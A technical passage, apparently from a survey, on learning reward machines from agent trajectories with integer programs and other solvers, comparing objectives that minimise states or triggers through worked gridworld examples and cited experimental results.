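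With K = 3, entering the coffee cell can move the machine from u₁ to u₂ on the first trip and from u₂ to u₃ on the second. The office then gives a reward only in u₃. This resolves every conflict but requires a larger program, with 81 edge variables for the nine recorded steps instead of the 36 needed with two machine states.

### The objective and the tie

Several machines of the smallest size may fit the data. Hyde and Santos choose between them by minimising

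z = Σ I(s, a, s′, i, j)

over all observed transitions (s, a, s′) and all pairs of different machine states i and j. Every edge from a machine state to itself is free, and so is every reward. Each hidden trigger adds 1.

The sum contains indicators, not edge variables, so it counts each distinct trigger once, however often it is used. If the agent fetched coffee in a hundred recorded episodes, entering the coffee cell would still add 1. However, the same move counts separately for each edge on which it changes the machine's state. In the machine that requires two trips, entering the coffee cell moves the machine from u₁ to u₂ and from u₂ to u₃, so z = 2.

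For the two original trajectories, step 3 of trajectory 1 starts in u₂ in all eight settings that satisfy the constraints. The trajectory begins in u₁, so the machine must change state before step 3, and z is at least 1. The machine can either move to u₂ when the agent enters the coffee cell and stay in u₂ when the agent returns to the hall, or stay in u₁ in the coffee cell and move to u₂ on the return.

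The other choices concern what happens when the agent arrives at the office. From u₁ the machine can stay or move to u₂, and from u₂ it can stay or move back to u₁. Each of these changes of state would be an unnecessary trigger and would add 1. The eight settings therefore consist of two with z = 1, four with z = 2 and two with z = 3. The two cheapest are:

| Recorded step | Reward | Trigger on entering the coffee cell | Trigger on returning to the hall |
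|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1: hall → coffee | 0 | u₁ → u₂ | u₁ → u₁ |
| Trajectory 1: coffee → hall | 0 | u₂ → u₂ | u₁ → u₂ |
| Trajectory 1: hall → office | 1 | u₂ → u₂ | u₂ → u₂ |
| Trajectory 2: hall → office | 0 | u₁ → u₁ | u₁ → u₁ |

The solution with the trigger on entering sets O(1, 1, 1, 2), O(1, 2, 2, 2), O(1, 3, 2, 2) and O(2, 1, 1, 1) to 1 and the other 12 edge variables to 0. The alternative differs only in the first two steps, where O(1, 1, 1, 1) = O(1, 2, 1, 2) = 1.

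Both solutions satisfy every constraint and have the same objective value, so a solver could return whichever it finds first. These are the two candidates that no data from the corridor can separate, so the choice doesn't change the rewards that the reward machine predicts there. It does affect what a person would learn from the reward machine, because one version places the important event at the coffee machine and the other at the exit.

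### Reading off the machine

To extract the machine, the learner goes through the recorded steps and finds the edge variable that equals 1 for each. If O(m, n, i, j) = 1, it sets the machine's next state from uᵢ on that transition to uⱼ and sets the reward to the one recorded at that step. Two steps can never produce contradictory entries, because the successor and reward constraints have already excluded that possibility. The solution with the trigger on entering the coffee cell gives this machine:

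| Machine state | Move | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | hall → coffee | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | hall → office | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ | coffee → hall | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | hall → office | u₂ | 1 |

A complete table for these three moves would have six rows, but two are missing. One is the move from the coffee cell to the hall in u₁, which can never happen if entering the coffee cell always moves the machine to u₂. The other is the move from the hall to the coffee cell in u₂, which happens whenever an agent with coffee goes back to the coffee machine but appears in neither trajectory. Hyde and Santos's extraction procedure creates entries only for recorded steps, so anyone who wants to use the machine elsewhere needs a rule for the missing rows. Leaving the machine in its current state would be a natural choice, since triggers are meant to be rare, but that assumption is untested by the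 data.

### Data that break the tie

Suppose that a lobby runs along one side of the corridor, with a door to each of the three cells. An agent can now leave the coffee cell without going back to the hall. The learner records two more trajectories, one with coffee and one without:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 3 | hall → coffee, reward 0 | coffee → lobby, reward 0 | lobby → office, reward 1 |
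| Trajectory 4 | hall → lobby, reward 0 | lobby → office, reward 0 | |

There are now nine recorded steps and 36 edge variables. The move from lobby to office has produced rewards of both 1 and 0, so the machine must be in different states when the agent leaves the lobby in trajectories 3 and 4.

If entering the coffee cell is the trigger, no other move has to change the machine's state. In trajectory 3, the machine is in u₂ when the agent reaches the lobby, and the office gives a reward. In trajectory 4, the machine is in u₁ at the lobby, and the office gives none. The machine still fits the original trajectories. The same trigger explains both conflicts, so the objective value is still 1.

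If entering the coffee cell is not a trigger, the agent leaves that cell with the machine still in u₁. Trajectory 1 then requires the return to the hall to be a trigger, as before. The agent enters the lobby from the coffee cell in trajectory 3 and from the hall in trajectory 4, both times with the machine in u₁. The machine must be in different states after these two moves, so one of them must be a second trigger, and the cost is at least 2. Entering the coffee cell is therefore the trigger in every solution of cost 1. There is only one such solution, because any other change of state would add to the cost.

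Two solutions with different triggers have an objective value of exactly 2. In one, the machine changes state when the agent leaves the coffee cell by either door, which is a reasonable description of the task. In the other, it changes state when the agent goes from the coffee cell to the hall or from the hall to the lobby. This second machine reproduces all nine recorded rewards, even though u₂ means "has coffee" when the agent is in the hall and "has no coffee" when the agent has come straight to the lobby.

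The data break the tie only because the objective counts distinct triggers. If it counted every use, all three solutions would tie at 2. The solution triggered by entering the coffee cell uses that trigger twice, in trajectories 1 and 3, and each of the two alternatives uses two triggers once each.

Hyde and Santos note that the program is easy to adapt to events that depend only on the state the agent enters, and they use this version in their experiments. The indicators then group records by s′ instead of by the whole transition. In the example, entering the lobby is the same event whether the agent comes from the hall or from the coffee cell, so from u₁ both moves must lead to the same machine state. Both alternatives with objective value 2 break this rule.

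With events of this kind, trajectories in the corridor can be enough to locate the trigger, without a lobby. An agent that walks back from the office also enters the hall. If entering the hall moved the machine from u₁ to u₂, an agent that went to the office, returned to the hall and went to the office again would earn 1 on its second visit. If a recorded trajectory shows an agent taking this route and earning nothing, the only solution with objective value 1 is the one in which entering the coffee cell is the trigger.

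## What minimising transitions prefers

Hyde and Santos prioritise having few machine states over having few hidden triggers. The arguments for the two preferences overlap, but the preferences can conflict, and either can lead to a wrong rule.

### The case for few states and few triggers

The main argument for few machine states is that they reduce overfitting. The prefix-tree machine, at the other extreme, only memorises its data. A machine with two states reuses them across many trajectories, so what one trajectory reveals about a state applies to the others. A small machine is also easier to read, and the program that finds it is smaller, since the number of edge variables grows with K².

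Using few triggers also reduces overfitting. Suppose the data contain 100 distinct moves, and the machine has two states and cannot return to u₁ after leaving it. Each move either takes the machine out of u₁ or leaves it there, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible machines. Only 5,051 of them have two triggers or fewer. If one of these reproduces a long record of rewards, the match is less likely to be luck.

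*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) makes this kind of argument precise without assuming that the truth is simple. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a rule's error rate on m recorded cases and its error rate on new ones is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/m). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. If each trajectory ends in a reward of 0 or 1, d is at most 100 for the full set of machines and at most 12 for those with no more than two triggers. However, the bound assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one distribution, which does not hold when the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

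Hyde and Santos justify the objective by saying they want simple, interpretable models. Drawings of automata usually leave out self-loops, the transitions from a state to itself, so a machine with few triggers has few labelled arrows. Minimising triggers does not make the search easier, because once K is fixed the solver could otherwise stop at the first solution that fits, but now it must also prove that no solution has fewer triggers. In *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization*, Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues (2023) learn automata that pick out unusual sequences, and they use a constant objective when they only need the smallest automaton.

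### When the two preferences conflict

Because the number of states comes first, the search can choose a machine with many triggers over a slightly larger one with few. Suppose a building's exit pays 1 if the agent has visited room A and later room B. Three passages lead from A to B, and the agent can also enter each passage directly from the entrance. The learner has seven trajectories, all ending with the same move from the lobby to the exit:

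| Route | Trajectories | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| entrance → A → a passage → B → lobby → exit | 3, one for each passage | 1 |
| entrance → a passage → B → lobby → exit | 3, one for each passage | 0 |
| entrance → A → lobby → exit | 1 | 0 |

A three-state machine can explain these rewards with two triggers. It moves to u₂ when the agent enters A, and from u₂ to u₃ when the agent leaves B for the lobby. If machines may not return to earlier states, as in Hyde and Santos's experiments, a two-state machine also fits, but it needs three triggers, one for each move from A into a passage. The deepening search stops at two states and returns this machine. If a fourth passage opened, and unfamiliar moves left the machine's state unchanged, the two-state machine would wrongly predict no reward for using it, while the three-state machine would predict the reward correctly.

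A measure based on description length would weigh states against transitions. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) infer a task automaton from an expert's demonstrations, favouring automata with short encodings. Their encoding lists the number of states, the accepting states and every transition except self-loops. Its length grows roughly as m log n, where m is the number of listed transitions and n the number of states. With ten passages in the example, m log₂ n would be 10 for the two-state machine and about 3 for the three-state machine, so minimising this measure would select the larger machine.

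The ban on returning to earlier states also affects which machine is smallest. Hyde and Santos give the example of a patrol that starts again after each round of A, B, C and D. A machine with a loop needs four states and four triggers for any number of rounds. Without a loop, the machine needs separate states for each round, so a record of three rounds takes 12 states and 11 triggers, and the resulting machine can't track a fourth. The ban does no harm in their experiments, because none of the true machines there returns to a state it has left.

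### A precedent in sequence classification

A penalty on changes of state had already appeared in work on classifying sequences. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, learned automata that recognise, for instance, which goal a person is pursuing from a list of their actions. They learned a separate automaton for each class by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is like an integer linear program except that some variables may take fractional values. The program minimises

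Σ cₙ + λₑ Σ e(q, σ) + λₜ Σ tₙ

where n runs over the nodes of the training data's prefix tree, q over the automaton's states and σ over the input symbols. The cost of wrong predictions at node n is cₙ. The variable e(q, σ) is 1 if the symbol σ takes the automaton from q to a different state, and 0 if it leaves the automaton in q. The variable tₙ is 1 unless the automaton has reached an absorbing state, one that it can never leave. The weights λₑ and λₜ determine how much the penalties matter relative to accuracy.

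The middle term is Hyde and Santos's objective with input symbols in place of observed transitions. Unlike theirs, this program defines a next state for every pair of state and symbol, including pairs that never occur in training. Changing state on such a pair would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the optimal automaton stays in its current state. The penalty thus supplies a default for unfamiliar inputs, which Hyde and Santos's extraction procedure lacks.

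Shvo and colleagues report that penalising transitions and rewarding absorbing states significantly improved generalisation. They compared their automata with ones that maximised training accuracy and treated size as secondary:

| Dataset | Accuracy with penalties | Average states | Accuracy of comparison automata | Average states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island (players' actions in an educational game) | 78% | 3.9 | 46% | 166.6 |
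| MIT-AR (sensor readings from a home) | 57% | 3.0 | 36% | 18.3 |
| StarCraft (scripted players' actions) | 43% | 8.8 | 38% | 170.4 |
| ALFRED (simulated household tasks) | 99% | 5.1 | 94% | 26.8 |
| BootCompleted (malware) | 59% | 9.7 | 69% | 321.3 |
| BatteryLow (malware) | 60% | 8.9 | 73% | 325.1 |

The smaller, penalised automata did much better on the two noisiest datasets and worse on both malware datasets. These figures do not isolate the effect of the transition penalty, because the penalised automata were also limited to five or ten states and the comparison automata were not. The comparison automata merged nodes of the training tree only where every continuation had the same label, and gave each remaining node its own state. Shvo and colleagues did not report a test with only the transition penalty removed.

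Another reason not to carry the finding over to reward machines is that the two programs treat errors differently. Shvo and colleagues' program weighs the penalty against accuracy, so it can leave an odd training sequence misclassified if fitting it would take too many transitions. This helps when the data are noisy. Hyde and Santos's program has to reproduce every recorded reward, so it cannot treat a strange record as noise, and it minimises the number of triggers only among machines that already fit perfectly.

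An advantage of the stricter approach is that it has no weight to tune. Shvo and colleagues usually chose the transition weight from 11 values between 0.0001 and 10 by testing on held-out data, and they note that the right value depends on the amount of noise. Christoffersen and colleagues, who applied the same learner to non-Markov rewards, set the transition penalty to 0.6 for their hallway, 0.3 for two grid worlds and 0.01 for a task that gave a reward only for one exact sequence of six actions. A low value makes sense for the last task, since almost every correct action has to change the automaton's state.

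### A case where the cheapest rule is wrong

Suppose the office O pays 1 if the agent arrives with a hot drink. The agent can get one in the coffee room C or the tea room T, both of which lie behind a gate G. It starts in the hall H, which connects the gate to the office. The learner has three trajectories, in which every reward before the last step is 0:

| Trajectory | Final reward |
|---|---|
| H → G → C → G → H → O | 1 |
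| H → G → T → G → H → O | 1 |
| H → O | 0 |

The move from hall to office has earned both 1 and 0, so the machine needs two states. The third trajectory makes that move from u₁ and earns 0, so the machine must have reached u₂ by the end of each of the other two. In a machine that never returns to u₁, the triggers must include at least one earlier move from every rewarded trajectory and none from any unrewarded one. The program chooses the smallest set of moves that meets these conditions.

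The true rule needs two triggers, one for each room. But both rewarded trajectories also go from the hall to the gate (H → G) and back (G → H), and the unrewarded one makes neither move. A single trigger on either move therefore fits all the data with an objective value of 1, and the machine then represents the rule "the office gives a reward if the agent has passed the gate".

More data of the same kind would not help. After a thousand trips to each room, the gate rule would still cost 1 and the true rule 2. With five rooms behind the gate, all of them in the data, the true rule would cost 5. What the learner lacks is a trajectory in which the agent passes the gate without getting a drink:

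H → G → H → O, with a final reward of 0.

This trajectory rules out both H → G and G → H as triggers. The rewarded trajectories have no other moves in common before the last step, so the machine needs a separate trigger for each room. It can change state when the agent enters or leaves the coffee room, and likewise for the tea room, which gives four solutions with an objective value of 2. Letting the machine return to u₁ would not add a fifth solution with this value. As in the coffee example, the solutions differ only in where they place the triggers, and they predict the same rewards on this map.

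Events that depend only on the cell the agent enters would not have prevented the original mistake, because entering G and entering H would each still add 1 to the objective. But they would break the four-way tie. In the new trajectory, the agent enters both G and H without earning anything, so the only solution with an objective value of 2 uses entering C and entering T as the triggers.

### What counts as one trigger

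How much a rule adds to the objective depends on what the objective counts. For example, a coffee machine may stand on an open tile that an agent can enter from four sides. If triggers are whole transitions and the data include the agent entering from each side without coffee, the rule "entering this tile gives the agent coffee" adds 4. If triggers are arrival states, the same rule adds 1. A slippery floor could raise the first number further, because two actions that produce the same move count as different transitions.

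Counting whole transitions also favours placing triggers at bottlenecks. If the agent enters the coffee tile from four sides but always leaves to the east, one trigger on the exit replaces four on the entrances. The machine still predicts the recorded rewards, but a reader would look for the important event in the wrong place. Hyde and Santos avoid this problem in their experiments by using arrival states.

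Lutz and colleagues try two units for their automata. One penalty counts every symbol that takes the automaton from a state to a different one, as Shvo and colleagues' does. Another counts each pair of states that at least one symbol connects, however many symbols do so. The table applies these ideas to changes from u₁ to u₂, assuming the data include every way of triggering them:

| Rule | Whole transitions | Arrival states | Connected pairs of states |
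|---|---|---|---|
| Has gone through the gate from the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has visited the coffee room or the tea room | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Has entered one tile with four open sides | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Has stepped in any of 30 separate puddles, each with four open sides | 120 | 30 | 1 |

A person would see "has stepped in a puddle" as one simple event, but the program counts it as 30 or 120 unrelated ones. Any doorway that the agent happened to use on every trip through the puddles would therefore give an explanation with fewer transitions. Counting connected pairs of states removes this bias, but also most of the protection against overfitting. Once there is one trigger from u₁ to u₂, any number of others could be added without increasing the count, including a separate one for each rewarded trajectory. Lutz and colleagues point out that automata learned with different penalties may classify sequences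 differently, and they leave the choice of penalty to the user.

Statistical theory does not settle the choice either. Sterkenburg notes that measures of a single rule's complexity, such as its number of parameters, change with how the problem is described. The trigger count has this weakness. If someone redrew the office map with cells half as wide, the coffee machine would cover four cells, and a rule with a trigger count of 1 using arrival states could have a count of 4 for the same task. The theory supports choosing from a limited set of rules, but its guarantees are relative to that set, and a different ranking of rules would have its own guarantees.

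The size of a rule also depends on the form of the machine. *FORM* (2025) learns reward machines whose transitions use first-order logic. It represents an "or" by two edges between the same pair of states, and the user sets the maximum number of such edges. "Coffee or tea" is therefore a larger rule than "coffee" in that system too. An "and" can require many triggers in a single machine. Suppose the agent needs both coffee and the mail, each from one tile, in either order. A single machine needs four triggers, because it has to respond to coffee with and without the mail, and to the mail with and without coffee. Two small automata, one for each item, would need one trigger apiece. With three items, the single machine needs 12 triggers and the collection needs three. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) uses such collections in place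 of single automata, and notes that this biases the search towards tasks that are simpler to express as a collection.

Event labels would bring the number of transitions closer to a person's idea of simplicity. The automata of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues read tile colours, so all the water on their map is one symbol, and a rule about touching water needs only one transition out of a state. This requires someone to decide in advance that all water tiles are alike.

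### When the preference tracks the true rule

The objective measures simplicity by how few places or moves on the recorded map have to change the machine's memory. This suits tasks in which each important event happens in one place, such as collecting the mail from a single mail room. It works less well when the same event can happen in many places, or when several events serve the same purpose.

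Even for a suitable task, the program is certain to return the true machine only if the recorded trajectories rule out every smaller machine and every other machine of the same size with as few or fewer triggers. In practice, the data must include near misses, such as the walk to the gate and back, in which the agent does almost everything a successful trajectory involves but leaves out the event that matters.

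An agent that acts on a wrong rule will sometimes produce the near miss itself. With the gate machine, the shortest route to a predicted reward is H → G → H → O, which is also the trajectory that refutes the machine. Hyde and Santos attribute their agents' erratic early performance to wrong patterns like this, and observe that the agents could easily test them.

It is harder to discover that a rule is too narrow. If the agent had only ever fetched coffee, and had also walked to the gate and back without reward, the machine with the fewest transitions would require a visit to the coffee room. An agent using that machine would fetch coffee every time, earn the predicted reward of 1, and have no reason to try the tea room. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the same difficulty: trajectories from a policy that exploits the current machine cluster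 around near-optimal paths, and may omit the failures and alternative routes that the learner needs.

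## Other ways to encode the search

Hyde and Santos's program is one of several ways to search for a reward machine. Other researchers use fewer variables, supply event labels, tolerate errors, use a different kind of solver or let the machine return to earlier states. These choices affect how much data the search can handle and whether it returns the smallest machine that fits.

### Machines that cannot go back

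In their experiments, Hyde and Santos stop the machine from returning to earlier states by keeping only the edge variables O(m, n, i, j) with j ≥ i. For a machine with K states, this leaves K(K + 1)/2 variables for each recorded step instead of K², or 10 instead of 16 when K is four.

The restriction also removes duplicates. Apart from u₁, the numbering of the machine states is arbitrary, so the unrestricted program contains each machine under up to (K − 1)! numberings. The four-state patrol has six, and a solver may have to consider all of them before it can prove that no better machine exists. With j ≥ i, the patrol has only one numbering, which follows the order in which the agent reaches the states.

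The price is that a repeating patrol needs new states for every lap. The table shows how this happens when the agent earns 1 for each completed round, no recorded trajectory continues past the third reward, and the data contain enough near misses to tell every stage of the patrol apart:

| Event | With a loop, every lap | Without, lap 1 | Without, lap 2 | Without, lap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter A | u₁ → u₂ | u₁ → u₂ | u₅ → u₆ | u₉ → u₁₀ |
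| enter B | u₂ → u₃ | u₂ → u₃ | u₆ → u₇ | u₁₀ → u₁₁ |
| enter C | u₃ → u₄ | u₃ → u₄ | u₇ → u₈ | u₁₁ → u₁₂ |
| enter D, reward 1 | u₄ → u₁ | u₄ → u₅ | u₈ → u₉ | u₁₂ → u₁₂ |

With 12 states, the restricted program has 78 edge variables for each recorded step, while the unrestricted program needs only 16 to find the loop. The deepening search also has to rule out every size from 2 to 11 before it reaches 12.

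Hyde and Santos acknowledge the extra computation but argue that the machines they infer are "equally expressive", because the data consist of finitely many finite trajectories. This is true of the recorded trajectories, because a trajectory with N steps changes the machine's state at most N times. A machine with a separate copy of every state for each step can therefore do whatever a machine with loops does over those N steps.

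A finite reward machine that cannot return to a state it has left cannot match the patrol on trajectories of every length. If it has K states, it changes state at most K − 1 times in an episode. After the last change, a given move always earns the same reward, so the machine's rewards are Markov from then on. The patrol's rewards never become Markov, however long the episode lasts.

The 12-state machine goes wrong immediately after the third lap. It remains in u₁₂, where entering D earns 1, so it predicts another reward every time the agent leaves D and re-enters it. An agent that relied on this prediction would keep leaving and re-entering D instead of starting a fourth lap.

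The restriction suits tasks that end with a single delivery, but not the tasks in *Learning Reward Machines* by Toro Icarte and colleagues. In one of them, an agent presses a button in one room, and a cookie appears at random in one of two others. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again, in episodes of 5,000 steps. A machine can track this with four states, which stand for "no cookie", "cookie in an unknown room", "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room". It returns to "no cookie" each time the agent eats one. A machine that could not return to an earlier state would need new states for every cookie.

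### Variables for steps or for shared beginnings

Hyde and Santos give every recorded step its own variables, even when two trajectories begin with the same moves and so must take the machine through the same states. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this duplication by first merging the trajectories into a prefix tree and then assigning a machine state to each node. Their mixed-integer program has two main sets of binary variables:

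- x(n, u) = 1 if the machine is in state u at node n;
- d(u, σ, u′) = 1 if event σ takes the machine from u to u′.

Four constraints connect them:

- Σ x(n, u) = 1 for every node n, summing over u;
- x(root, u₁) = 1;
- Σ d(u, σ, u′) = 1 for every machine state u and event σ, summing over u′;
- x(p, u) + x(n, u′) − 1 ≤ d(u, σ, u′) for every node n other than the root, where p is its parent and σ is the event between them.

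The left side of the last constraint equals 1 only if the machine is in u at the parent and in u′ at the node, in which case the machine must have a transition from u to u′ on that event. Otherwise the left side is 0 or −1 and the constraint has no effect. The program needs no continuity constraint, because a node's single state is both the end of one step and the start of the next. The third sum must equal exactly 1, so the machine has a next state for every event in every state. The solver can choose that next state arbitrarily for combinations that never occur in the data.

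This program places no constraints on rewards, because its purpose is to predict observations in environments that are partly hidden. Adapting it to Hyde and Santos's problem takes one more constraint. Suppose two nodes have the same incoming transition but different rewards, and their parents are p and p′. The machine must be in different states at the two parents:

x(p, u) + x(p′, u) ≤ 1 for every machine state u.

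The objective is then the sum of d(u, σ, u′) over all events and all pairs of different states.

The two corridor trajectories used to illustrate the prefix tree have eight recorded steps, and their tree has seven nodes. With two machine states, Hyde and Santos's encoding needs 68 variables: 32 edge variables, 16 transition indicators and 20 reward indicators. The tree encoding needs 30: 14 node variables and 16 transition variables. If the agent repeated the five-step trajectory another hundred times and the learner kept every copy, Hyde and Santos's encoding would gain 2,000 edge variables and the tree encoding would not change. However, the tree saves no variables after two trajectories diverge, even if the agent later returns to the same cell and makes the same moves.

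### Compressing the traces

Toro Icarte and colleagues also shorten their data before building the tree. Their learner receives event labels, and an agent in a long hallway produces the same label at every step. They replace each run of identical labels with one label, but always keep a trajectory's first label separate. This reduces a million recorded steps to between about 26,000 and 49,000, depending on the task.

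The learned machine then has to run on uncompressed data, where it might change state again when a label repeats. An additional constraint prevents this:

d(u, σ, u′) ≤ d(u′, σ, u′).

If σ takes the machine from u to u′, then another σ must leave it in u′.

Compression is safe only if repetition carries no information. Xu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop at certain intersections for exactly one time unit. The first "stop" label takes their reward machine from "driving" to "stopped", and a second one takes it to a state for traffic violations. Compression would make legal and illegal stops look the same, and the additional constraint would rule out the machine that distinguishes them.

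Hyde and Santos would gain little from this technique because their events are individual transitions or arrival squares, which rarely repeat from one step to the next unless the agent walks into a wall.

### Integer programming against local search

Toro Icarte and colleagues judge a machine by how well its state narrows down what the agent can see next. Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have followed σ in the data while the machine was in state u. Each recorded step adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the size of this set.

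In the hallway of the cookie task, an agent without memory may next see any of five things: the button room, or either of the other two rooms with or without a cookie. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain: the button room, the green room with a cookie and the blue room without one. The step's contribution to the objective falls from log 5 ≈ 1.61 to log 3 ≈ 1.10.

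An integer program cannot take the logarithm of a variable, so it needs a further binary variable y(u, σ, m), which is 1 if N(u, σ) has m members. The cost z(n) at a node then satisfies

z(n) ≥ Σ y(u, σ, m) log m − (1 − x(n, u)) log M

for every machine state u, where σ is the label leading to the node, the sum runs over m, and M is an upper limit on m. If the machine is in u at the node, the last term disappears and z(n) must be at least the logarithm. If it is in another state, the last term makes the right side zero or negative. The objective adds up the costs, weighting each node by the number of trajectories that pass through it.

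Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the integer linear program with constraint programming, local search and tabu search. Constraint programming is also exact but accepts a wider range of formulas. Its only decision variables are the next states d(u, σ). With 10 states and 20 labels, it needs 200 variables, while the integer program needs 2,000 binary variables for the transitions and more for the nodes. Local search starts from a random machine, examines all its neighbours, which are the machines that differ from it by one transition, and moves to the best one. When no neighbour is better than the current machine, it restarts from another random machine. Tabu search moves to the best neighbour even if it is worse than the current machine, but avoids the last 100 machines it visited.

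The comparison covered 120 problems from three tasks, with machines of up to 5 or 10 states. Each method had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores. Each row of the table covers 30 problems and gives the number on which each of the four methods found the best solution. Ties count for every method involved.

| Recorded steps | Steps after compression | Integer program | Constraint programming | Local search | Tabu search |
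|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41–59 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 268–487 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2,597–4,943 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,875–48,663 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |

The integer program found the best solution to every small problem but to none of the large ones. In a task where the agent has to find two keys, with a million steps and up to 10 states, its solutions had objective values 63% higher on average than those of local search, where lower is better. The integer program ran on Gurobi, a sophisticated commercial solver, while the local search was a simple Python script.

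These results do not show how Hyde and Santos's program would compare, because it has no logarithms and a much simpler objective. Switching to local search would also lose a guarantee, because an exact solver can prove that no two-state machine fits and that a third state is therefore necessary. Local search may miss a two-state machine that exists, so a deepening search based on it could return a machine with more states than necessary.

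Toro Icarte and colleagues do not need such a proof, since they cap the number of states rather than minimise it. Extra states can only lower the optimal cost. In the two-key task with 10,000 steps, the lowest average cost fell from 176.7 with up to 5 states to 145.4 with up to 10. Their exact methods, if run to completion, therefore guarantee the best predictions within the limit, but not the smallest machine.

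### Labels given or inferred

Event labels make the search much smaller. The office map that Xu and colleagues use has 9 × 12 = 108 squares. If arriving at each square counts as a separate event, a four-state machine in the tree encoding has up to 16 × 108 = 1,728 transition variables. With eight labels that never occur together, plus "no event", it has up to 16 × 9 = 144. Labels also make the tree smaller, because two routes through different squares become one branch if they produce the same labels.

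But the labels have to include whatever the reward depends on. Suppose the corridor with a lobby had a detector for the office but none for coffee. An agent that goes from the hall to the coffee cell, back to the hall and on to the office earns 1. An agent that visits the lobby instead of the coffee cell earns 0. Both trajectories produce the labels "none, none, office", so no machine of any size that reads these labels can give them different rewards. A learner that reads the raw transitions can distinguish the trajectories and needs a machine with only two states.

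*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) takes an approach between these two. Its machines replace the labelling function with a symbolic formula on each transition that determines when the machine takes it. The learning algorithm infers the machine along with a policy. If the state includes coordinates, for instance, one formula could cover a whole room that Hyde and Santos's learner would treat as a list of separate squares.

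### Fitting every reward or tolerating errors

Hyde and Santos treat the recorded rewards as hard constraints. Christoffersen and colleagues instead let their automata misclassify some histories and add a penalty for transitions that change the state, so the weight on that penalty determines how much evidence is needed to justify a transition. Suppose each misclassified history adds a penalty of 1. With a weight of 0.6, adding one transition lowers the total penalty if it corrects a single history. If the correction takes two transitions, they add 1.2, which is more than the 1 they remove, so the optimal automaton leaves the error in place. With a weight of 0.01, it could add up to 99 transitions to correct one history.

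The resulting automaton has the best balance of errors and size for the chosen weights, so it may not fit all the data or be the smallest automaton that does. In Hyde and Santos's program, by contrast, a single faulty reward can force an extra machine state.

Lutz and colleagues work with data that contain no rewards or labels of any kind. They have a set of sequences and a rough idea of how many are abnormal, and they look for the smallest automaton that accepts about that many. In place of consistency, their program requires

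ℓ ≤ Σ α(w, q) ≤ u

where the sum runs over sequences w and automaton states q, and α(w, q) is 1 if the automaton ends w in q and q is an accepting state. If a user expects between 10% and 20% of the sequences to be abnormal, ℓ and u are those percentages of the total.

Lutz and colleagues prove that trying one state, then two, and so on finds the smallest automaton that meets the bounds, if one exists. However, that automaton may accept the right number of sequences but the wrong ones. They tested the method on seven sets of plans for household tasks, in which about a tenth of the plans belonged to other tasks. In every test, a two-state automaton met the bounds in less than 0.2 seconds. Its F1 score, which is 1 if there are no missed anomalies and no false alarms, was 1.00 for three of the tasks but 0.46 for the worst. Recorded rewards constrain the search much more than a count does, because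 a reward machine must reproduce every one of them.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula whose variables are true or false, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Xu and colleagues propose building one formula for each number of machine states k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The formula for k is satisfiable if and only if some reward machine with k states fits the data, and the values that satisfy it describe such a machine.

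They leave the details of the formula to earlier work on learning automata. Lutz and colleagues modelled their own constraints on one of these earlier encodings, which makes it easy to see what the formula could look like. Their program links the tree to the automaton with

x(p, u) + d(u, σ, u′) − 1 ≤ x(n, u′).

This constraint uses the same three variables as Toro Icarte and colleagues' constraint, in a different order. If the machine is in u at the parent and has a transition from u to u′ on σ, it must be in u′ at the node. This means that x(p, u) is false, d(u, σ, u′) is false, or x(n, u′) is true. If two records of the same move have different rewards, at least one of x(p, u) and x(p′, u) must also be false for each u.

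The first k with a satisfiable formula is the smallest possible number of states, but the solver does not minimise anything else. In the corridor example with two trajectories and four recorded steps, eight ways of assigning two machine states fit the data, with one, two or three triggers. A satisfiability solver could return any of them. To get the fewest triggers, one could add a limit on their number and lower it until the formula became unsatisfiable.

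Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of labelled traces is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They found that satisfiability solvers did not scale to large problems. In their experiments they used a faster method that merges states but does not guarantee the smallest machine.

### Answer-set programming

In answer-set programming, the user describes a problem with logical rules, and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses a system called ILASP to learn the rules instead. ILASP receives a list of permitted rules and a set of examples, and selects rules that give the right result for every example. The examples are traces of event labels, and the rules describe an automaton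 with one special state for success and one for failure. The automaton recognises whether an agent has completed its task, but does not emit numerical rewards.

*FORM* describes how the rules work. One kind of rule states that an edge exists between two states. Another kind gives a condition under which the edge fails. For example, "the edge fails if coffee is absent" makes it an edge for coffee, and adding "the edge fails if mail is present" makes it an edge for coffee without mail. With |U| states, |P| event labels and at most k edges from one state to another, the list contains

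(|U| − 2)(|U| − 1)k

possible edges and 2|P| times as many possible conditions. An automaton for Officeworld with four ordinary states, two special ones and k = 1 has 20 possible edges and 320 possible conditions to choose from. Allowing a second edge, so that an automaton can express "coffee or mail", doubles both numbers.

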